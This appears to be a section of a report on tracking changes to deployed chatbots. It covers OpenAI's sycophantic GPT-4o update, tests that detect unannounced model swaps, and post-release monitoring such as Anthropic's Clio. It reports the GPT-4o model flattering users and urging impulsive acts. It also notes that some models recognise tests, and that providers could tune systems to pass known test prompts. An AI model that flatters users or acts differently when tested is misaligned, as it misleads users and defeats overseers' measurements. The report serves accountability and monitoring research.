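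The slices also differed between providers. After their updates, GPT-3 improved most on geography and did worst on basketball, while a model from Cohere improved most on baseball and did worst on geography. A customer therefore can't use one provider's update to predict the effects of another's.

The method requires the old version's answers and knowledge of which answers are correct. Eyuboglu and colleagues took the old answers from two existing databases of model predictions. A provider can run both versions before a release, which makes it the obvious party to publish a ChangeList. Deployers can do the same on a smaller scale while both versions are available, or save the old version's answers before it becomes unavailable.

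A ChangeList relies on correct answers, which questions about bias may not have. For example, there may be no correct amount for a chatbot to invest in a startup, even though the amount clearly shouldn't depend on the founder's gender. For such questions, a ChangeList would have to report how the gap between groups has changed.

### A change record for the GPT-4o update

After updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it had made and tested the update. Its description shows what a full change record might contain. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The same kind of record would also be useful for bias between groups, although that is a different fault.

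OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had tried to improve the model's default personality and had given too much weight to short-term feedback, but it did not describe the tests. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), appeared on 2 May and was much more detailed. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, said he had found the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

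The second account explains how OpenAI trains such an update. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether the answer is correct and another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

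OpenAI could have published the following record on 25 April and added the last three rows as events happened. All the facts come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished on 25 April. |
| Part changed | The weights, through new post-training. |
| What is new | A reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. |
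| Purpose | A default personality that feels more intuitive and works better across many tasks. |
| Expected difference | A fairly subtle change in behaviour. |
| Tests | Standard test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness. Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. Hands-on trials by expert testers. A trial with a small share of users. |
| Results | The standard tests looked good in general. The users in the trial seemed to like the new version. |
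| Doubts | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style. |
| Not tested | Sycophancy. The company has discussed this risk in GPT-4o for some time but has no release test for it. |
| Decision | Release, because users in the trial responded well. |
| Added 27 April | Early use and feedback show that the behaviour is not acceptable. Late in the evening, OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the problem. |
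| Added 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Added 2 May | Likely cause: several changes that each looked beneficial weakened the main reward signal in combination. Sycophancy tests will become part of the release process. The original release notes contained too little information. |

The two rows on doubts and missing tests are the most useful. A model card for this version could have been accurate while listing only good results. From the record, readers would have learned that experienced testers were uneasy about the model's tone and that nobody had measured flattery. An outside researcher could then have tested for flattery on the first day.

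The record would not necessarily have stopped the release, because OpenAI already knew about the doubts and decided that the good results outweighed them, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Writing "not tested: sycophancy" next to the testers' concerns might have made someone reconsider. Publishing testers' concerns could also make them less frank. A company could reduce this problem by leaving out names, or by keeping the row in an internal version that it shows to auditors.

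Even in its fuller account, OpenAI gave no test scores and did not disclose how many users took part in the trial, how many testers had doubts, or how much weight the new reward signal carried. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the trial was large enough to detect a problem, or whether OpenAI overruled one hesitant tester or most of the team.

The case also shows that the record has to cover the combined model users receive and the tests of that model, as well as the separate edits. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments individually and then combines them into one updated model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, so a list of separate edits would have recorded a series of improvements.

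The 27 April edit to the system prompt needs its own dated row because it changed the product again. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday, Monday morning and Wednesday could have been using the new model first, then the new model with an edited prompt, then the old model. Without the dates, the three sets of results would be very hard to interpret.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Willison was pleased that users would finally get proper release notes.

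Eighteen months later, the first half of the promise looks better than the second. From 21 September to 30 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* contain six entries about new or updated models:

| Date | Model | Information on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for the Work and Codex tools | None |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Better at coding, computer use and professional work |
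| 7 October | GPT-6 in ordinary chats | Can mix text with visuals and interactive elements, and can start answering while still thinking |
| 15 October | GPT-Live-1.1, for voice | More natural accents and more varied short phrases |
| 16 October | GPT-6 Pro | Faster, better with tools, can split a task among several agents |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Supports a range of tasks, such as writing |

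The entries are prompt and cover some modest updates, such as the one to GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI even warns in the entry on GPT-6.1 Terra that the model may replace another as the default for some subscribers. But none of the six entries includes test results or describes a known weakness in how the model behaves. The closest they come is a practical limitation, such as a feature that does not work with a certain setting. So during these weeks OpenAI did not keep its promise to include limitations when it announced an update, though it may explain them in system cards.

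Readers cannot tell from the notes whether OpenAI announced every update, because unannounced updates would not appear there. The notes may also omit corrections. On 25 September, OpenAI's changelog for developers reported that the image-handling fault in GPT-6 Sol and Luna had been fixed. The ChatGPT notes had announced the arrival of both models in Work and Codex three days earlier, but their only entry for 25 September is about a security feature. The fault may never have affected ChatGPT, but someone who reads only the ChatGPT notes would not know about it.

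### Notice periods and contracts

Documentation is most useful when it is published before the change, while a deployer can still compare the old model with the new one. Facchini examined what providers commit to, using 43 passages from the public documents of six firms. Five of the firms make models, and the sixth, Together AI, is a hosting company through which Facchini had used DeepSeek's models. The table shows the notice firms say they give for generally available models, and what happened to the models in Facchini's study.

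| Firm | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Removal of DeepSeek-V3.1, with no announcement date to compare |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

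Only two retirements could be checked against a stated notice period, and in both, customers got half the notice stated. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal compliance, but the company gave no reason. Google had promised no notice for gemini-2.0-flash but gave some. Deployers should not build a testing schedule around the stated period, although two cases are too few to show that providers usually give less notice than they state.

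The notice periods also have little legal force. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or promised to announce changes to it, and every contract reserved the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. The periods appear mainly in documentation, which the provider can edit at any time. Anthropic's 60 days are in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. OpenAI's terms allow a customer to leave if the service loses important functions, and Mistral's terms promise "reasonable" notice without giving a number of days. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability.

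Facchini sorted the passages alone, with help from a language model, so there is no second person's classification to compare. The list of passages is public, however, and the finding about contracts is easy to check. That finding applies to standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. Together AI's terms, for example, rule out a guarantee of stability unless the customer has a separate order form. A deployer that can't negotiate better terms can still save the old model's answers to its own test questions before a shutdown is announced, when there is no deadline.

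## How outsiders can detect an unannounced change

When a provider changes a model without announcing it, outsiders can only look for signs in what the API returns. OpenAI's older API attaches a code called the system fingerprint to each answer, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names.

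Every model name returned many different codes. The pinned version gpt-4o-2024-05-13 returned the fewest, 37, while the pinned gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have received constant alerts. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, so a new one may mean only that a different group of machines answered. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API. Outsiders therefore have to compare the models' answers instead.

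### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first version, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and they took the paper as proof.

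The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper gave no evidence of lost capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were guessing, and further training had only reversed the guess.

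The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, which fits the critics' account, but 84% is too high for a March version that only guessed. The results probably disagree because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version could identify these easy cases by reasoning step by step. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason and answered in about four characters.

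The results on code also depend on what is counted. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs ran, compared with 52% of the March version's.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, since software built around the old answers may stop working. For bias, behaviour matters more than capability, because a chatbot that treats an applicant unfairly harms that applicant even if the model could have answered fairly.

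The results most relevant to bias come from 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. A study of its political leanings in March would have described opinions that the June version mostly declined to give. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question, but 27% of its opinions changed. To see how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance could not account for most of the 27%.

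OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate names, so this study measured a known change. Repeating benchmarks can reveal hidden changes, but it is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Statisticians would treat this as a two-sample problem. Let *P(y | x)* be the probability that an endpoint gives answer *y* to prompt *x* on the first date, and *Q(y | x)* the same probability on the second date. The tester has to decide between two hypotheses:

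$$H_0: P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\ \text{for all tested } x \text{ and all } y$$

$$H_1: P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)\ \text{for some tested } x \text{ and some } y$$

The tester sees only a sample of answers from *P* and a sample from *Q*. A false alarm occurs when the tester rejects H₀ although nothing has changed. The tester chooses the acceptable rate of false alarms, typically 5% or less. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change.

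Simply counting how often each answer appears does not work for long answers, because a model rarely writes the same 50 words twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers in pairs instead. Their measure of similarity, called a kernel, is the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token. From it they compute a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

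$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here *k* is the kernel, 𝔼 means an average over pairs, *y* and *y′* are answers from the first date, and *z* and *z′* are answers from the second. The statistic is large when answers from the same date resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other date.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with "Rome is old" and "Rome is big" in March, and with "Rome was old" and "Rome was big" in June. If each word is one token, the two March answers match at two positions, and so do the two June answers. A March answer and a June answer match at 1.5 positions on average. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero in a large sample.

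A permutation test can show whether a value is too large to be due to chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one. If the model has not changed, the real split should look like any other, so a very small p-value is evidence of a change.

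Gao and colleagues tried their method on models they had altered themselves. They collected about ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia passages. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the passages were unrelated to code.

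In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals and use their answers as the reference. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave a different mix of answers from the originals. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

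Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the costs add up if someone repeats the test every hour. The test can also miss small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that for smaller models it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from a quantised copy. They also trained software to distinguish the text of quantised models from that of the originals, and it did no better than chance.

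### Tracking log probabilities

The log probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues is both cheaper and more sensitive, because it uses the model's probabilities for the next token as well as the token it happened to choose. The method has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
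2. Repeat this several times on each date. If a token is missing from one list, fill in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log probabilities for each date.
4. Find the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the statistic *S*.
5. Run a permutation test on *S*.

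For *n* tokens, with $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the averages for token *i* on the two dates, the formula is:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The following made-up example has three tokens and three requests on each day:

| Token | Monday | Average | Thursday | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.59, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
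| It | −1.40, −1.37, −1.40 | −1.39 | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18 | −1.20 | 0.19 |
| The | −2.31, −2.29, −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30, −2.32, −2.28 | −2.30 | 0.00 |

*S* is (0.09 + 0.19 + 0.00) / 3, or about 0.093. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 60% to 55%, but six requests are too few for the permutation test to confirm the change. There are 20 ways to split them into two groups of three, and two of these (the real split and its mirror image) give the largest *S*. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, and even a larger change could not lower it. With ten requests on each day, there are 184,756 possible splits, so the same pattern would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

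To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for monitoring one model hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

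| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking could often detect a change to a model after a single step of fine-tuning on one example. All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA, a popular lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

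The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They could not know when real changes had happened, so they set a strict threshold, counting a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of which affected open-weight models, where customers might expect stability.

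The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies show how little a customer can learn by asking, though they do not confirm any particular change.

None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints had a suspected change, but a few months later Ristea and Mavroudis found OpenAI's fingerprint codes changing constantly. Many of the changes that alter the codes may have little effect on the answers. The strict rule would also have missed small shifts.

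### B3IT and prompts on a border

Log probability tracking does not work on most endpoints because they do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called B3IT that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

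The reason these prompts are so sensitive follows from the temperature formula. If only two tokens matter and the logit of the first is higher by a gap *d*, its chance of being the output at temperature *T* is:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose that a small change to the model raises the gap by 0.05:

| Prompt | Chance of the first token at *T* = 1 | Chance at *T* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Border input (gap rises from 0 to 0.05) | 50% → 51% | 50% → 99% |
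| Ordinary prompt (gap rises from 1 to 1.05) | 73% → 74% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need thousands of requests to detect the change with either prompt. At a very low temperature, the ordinary prompt becomes useless because the model always gives the same token. But the border input becomes extremely sensitive, because the change shifts its output from an even mix of two tokens to almost always one of them.

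Exact ties should be rare, but the researchers found many, which they attribute to rounding and to variation from other users' traffic. That variation is useful here because it tips a near tie sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

To set up B3IT, the tester tries many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these prompts 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. Each later check sends five prompts three times each. One prompt would not be enough because, if two tokens are equally likely, three requests all return the same token a quarter of the time by chance. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is only about one in a thousand.

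On the altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 76% of them within 2,000 prompts, without paying for extra reasoning.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. This is better evidence than the 2025 study had, because the company recorded the change independently of the researchers. It also suggests that an outsider could have detected the redirect without reading the changelog.

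### Tests of resold access

Some customers buy access through a relay, a company that resells access to many models, instead of from the model's maker. A relay can save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the customer requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5, although its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A bias audit of the real GPT-5 would not show how that service treats people.

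Comparing a relay with its own past is a poor test. *KBF* (2026) points out that relays often change suppliers and settings, which would trigger many alarms. And if a relay has used the wrong model from the start, there is no change to find. The tester needs answers from a source known to serve the real model, such as the maker's own API.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheap test of this kind. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random from a list, each language model tends to favour certain options. The researchers wrote five such prompts and collected 1,000 answers to each from a trusted source. To audit a relay, they send it each prompt 50 times, 250 requests in all, and use a chi-squared test to compare how often each option appears in its answers and in the trusted ones.

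This gives five p-values, $p_1$ to $p_5$, which the researchers combine with a formula called the Cauchy combination test:

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

The formula keeps weak results from masking a strong one. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the plain average is about 0.4, which would suggest nothing unusual, but the combined p-value is about 0.0005. This matters because two models may happen to name the same favourite colour but different favourite numbers.

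The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each one for each of the others. The results clearly separated the real models from the substitutes in all 240 pairings, including those within the same family. In a closer study of four of the models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

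A relay can fail an audit while serving the correct model. The researchers changed only the model's configuration, for example by adding a system prompt that asked for direct answers. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits under each of four moderate changes. Some minor changes also caused frequent failures, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under those. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the relay for an explanation.

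### What an alarm leaves open

With every method in this section, an alarm shows that the answers have changed but not why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours. In December 2025, it raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail. The alarm was correct, but Parasail had not set out to change the model. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider.

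An alarm is also weak evidence that the change matters. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in coding accuracy differences. The link to bias could be weaker still. Testers need a separate bias test to learn how the model treats job applicants with different names, because sending it the letter "x" doesn't show this.

A model may have changed even if a test raises no alarm. For example, a test that sends the letter "x" would probably miss the safety classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, because that prompt is unlikely to trigger it. Tests through the API also miss changes to a chatbot application's system prompt, memory or search tool. Tracking answers topic by topic would catch some of these changes but would cost more.

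Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. B3IT's developers cite a set of bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. At that rate, a tester who sends 15 requests would see the fault in only two or three of them on average.

An operator could sensibly run an inexpensive test of this kind every hour and repeat its full bias audit whenever the test signals a change. It would still need audits on a fixed schedule, because bias could change without the test signalling it, just as it could change while the model identifier stays the same.

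### Providers that withhold or evade

Providers decide how much outsiders can measure. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at a time, while Anthropic's returned none, according to Cai and colleagues. The limits on GPT-6 Astra rule out both log probability tracking and B3IT in its usual form, which needs a temperature at or near zero. Hidden reasoning also makes testing harder, because the first token the tester sees is not the first one the model generated. B3IT's developers had to drop two Amazon endpoints for this reason.

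Smaller restrictions can also hinder monitoring. On 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, so a one-token test no longer worked there, though it still worked on OpenAI's own API. The limit may have had an ordinary commercial reason, but such limits make monitoring more expensive.

A provider could also try to recognise test prompts and keep its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no prompt-based test can defeat a provider that knows the prompts and has tuned its system to pass. Testers can make recognition harder by varying their prompts and accounts, but this raises the cost and makes results harder to compare over time. In their paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues discuss such evasion only as a possibility, and argue that exposure would hurt a provider's reputation more than an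 undisclosed update would. This risk may deter a large company, but a relay that already sells one model under another's name has less to lose.

Evasion is therefore a bigger concern when testing for fraud than when testing for routine changes. A provider that replaces its servers or adjusts a filter usually has no reason to hide the effect from testers, and the methods above can catch many such changes.

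### Proof of which model answered

In principle, a provider could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. Testers could then check for a change without having to trust the provider or compare thousands of answers.

The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could handle a language model with 13 billion weights, but Chauvin and colleagues report that each proof still took several minutes. A chatbot that answers in seconds could not attach such a proof to every message, but a provider might be able to prove a small random sample of them. A later method, TOPLOC, greatly reduces the extra work by using compact summaries of the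 computation.

Trusted hardware is an alternative that takes fewer resources. The provider runs the model in a sealed part of the chip, which signs a report identifying the exact weights and software in use. If the provider changes either, the report changes. Customers still have to trust the provider to set the system up honestly, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the key management needed to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI.

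An outside auditor can't use any of these approaches without the provider's cooperation. Trusted hardware could also have the same problem as OpenAI's fingerprint codes. If the report changed with every minor server update, customers would get frequent alarms and couldn't tell which ones mattered. A more useful report would identify the weights, the system prompt and the server software separately, so that an auditor could see which had changed.

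## What monitoring after release involves

An operator that detects a change still has to find out whether the chatbot is treating its users well. An unchanged chatbot can also cause harm, for example if people start using it in ways that nobody tested. Both problems call for post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into at least partial use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-4.

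This broad definition includes change detection and many audits. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a chatbot that screens job applicants. Before launch, the firm gives it invented applications and checks the answers, which is pre-release evaluation. After launch, the firm sends the model the letter "x" every hour to see whether the provider has changed anything, which is change detection. Each week it also reviews real use, including applicants' complaints and the chatbot's recommendations. Finally, it hires an auditor to check the recommendation rates for men and women against a limit the firm set in advance.

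An auditor has to judge whether the chatbot meets a stated norm, while monitoring only has to track its behavior. The weekly figures may show that the chatbot recommends fewer women than it used to, but deciding whether the difference is acceptable requires a norm. This distinction is more useful than Metaxa and Engler's, which is that an audit is typically a snapshot and monitoring is ongoing, because a firm can repeat an audit every month.

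### The NIST report

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What the operator checks | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A shop's chatbot quotes the current returns policy |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Answers arrive as quickly at busy times as at quiet ones |
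| Human factors | Whether the system is open with users and serves them well | The chatbot does not flatter people into bad decisions |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Nobody has found wording that gets past the safety filter |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies | A recruitment chatbot does not ask applicants about pregnancy |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it has wide effects on people's lives | Wrong answers about voting are not keeping people from the polls |

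The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The report therefore records what practitioners find difficult and does not test any monitoring method. The number of participants is unclear because the report gives a total of more than 250, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

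None of the six categories is specifically about bias. The report's closest item is a workshop participant's question, listed under large-scale impacts, about how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others. This is harder to answer because operators often know little about who their users are, which the report lists as a gap. For example, an operator that doesn't know its users' ages can't tell whether older people get worse answers.

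Participants also complained that there are no trusted standards for monitoring and few reliable sets of correct answers to compare a live system with. They wanted agreed thresholds for how far performance can fall before someone has to act. Providers and deployers also share information poorly. Companies have little incentive to improve this, because a firm that reports its own failures may suffer for it while its competitors stay silent.

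The report leaves some basic questions open. Participants asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems it finds. They also asked whether the effort should depend on the level of risk and when an AI feature is too minor to monitor. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether to retest on a schedule or after particular events. A chatbot's operator needs to do both, since providers do not announce every change.

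### How a provider watches a live chatbot

A provider can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. It gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for errors and complaints, and then widens the release. Common faults show up quickly, but rare ones may not. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it. Once all users have the update, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

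During the rollout, the provider can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the update. Choosing what to compare is difficult because users may like a flawed update, as they seemed to in OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o. Average satisfaction, like an average test score, can also rise while a minority of users get worse answers.

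The provider can keep running a fixed set of test questions on the live system, but this works only if the questions are sensitive to the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company's tests did not pick up the decline. Part of the explanation, quoted in Willison's post *Anthropic*, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result would miss such mistakes, but a user watching Claude work would notice them. Rao and colleagues write that some models can also recognise a test, so their scores may not reflect how they behave with ordinary users.

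Real conversations avoid that problem. A provider can sample them and have a second language model grade each one, for instance on whether the chatbot refused a reasonable request. Automated grading can cover far more conversations than people could read, but the grader may share the chatbot's faults and so fail to flag a stereotype that the chatbot repeats. A single conversation also reveals little about unequal treatment, because it doesn't show what the chatbot would have told a different person.

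User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and hard to interpret. Anthropic began receiving complaints about the three bugs in early August 2025 and at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Reports are even less reliable for detecting bias. If a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than it suggests to men, she has no reason to complain unless she knows about the difference.

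Once a provider suspects a fault, it has to find the cause, limit the effects and tell customers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of this incident, shows the last stages. On 12 September, Anthropic announced that one of the bugs had also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3. Ten minutes later, it added that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place. It closed the incident on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints. A researcher who tested Claude that August can now see from these dates that the results may reflect a temporary fault.

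The quickest way to fix a bad update is often to roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback can't undo advice that people have already followed, and it doesn't help if the fault is elsewhere, such as in a search index. A rollback is also a change to the product, so the operator should record it and run the tests again.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, so a provider that reads these conversations to find faults intrudes on its users' privacy. But restricting access can make faults harder to investigate. Anthropic limits when its engineers can see conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. According to the passage that Willison quotes, this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the 2025 bugs.

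Anthropic's main compromise is Clio, a system that describes patterns across many conversations without showing staff the conversations themselves. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such descriptions, sets out its four stages:

1. A language model notes a particular feature of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar content and drops groups with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
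3. Another model writes a summary of each group.
4. A final model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary that contains names or other direct identifiers scores 1, and one with only general details scores 5.

The first stage has to protect privacy while keeping the detail that monitoring depends on. Its instructions, reprinted in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), are to write at most two sentences with no names, locations or other proper nouns, but to describe potentially harmful conversations specifically. Much of the protection relies on language models following such instructions correctly, so a name that the first model overlooks has to be caught later.

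Clio's safeguards can also remove evidence of bias. If a chatbot gives worse answers to people with certain names, a summary without names won't show it. A problem that appears in only 40 conversations may be lost when the software drops small groups. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers, who acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail and note that the system can't determine what a user intended.

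An operator can keep some group information if it decides in advance what to look for. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic ran Clio on 249,834 randomly sampled conversations from the Claude website to analyze 17 features, including the user's region and four measures of friction between users and Claude. A similar analysis could compare friction across regions and show where Claude serves people badly. It would not explain the difference, since people in different regions may ask for different things.

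Automated analysis can cover even larger samples. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether AI use disempowers people, used classifiers to process about 1.5 million Claude interactions from one week in December 2025, and no human reviewed the raw text. An initial screen selected 110,233 of them, or 7.35%, for further analysis. This saves a great deal of work, but any relevant conversation the screen misses is left out of the rest of the analysis.

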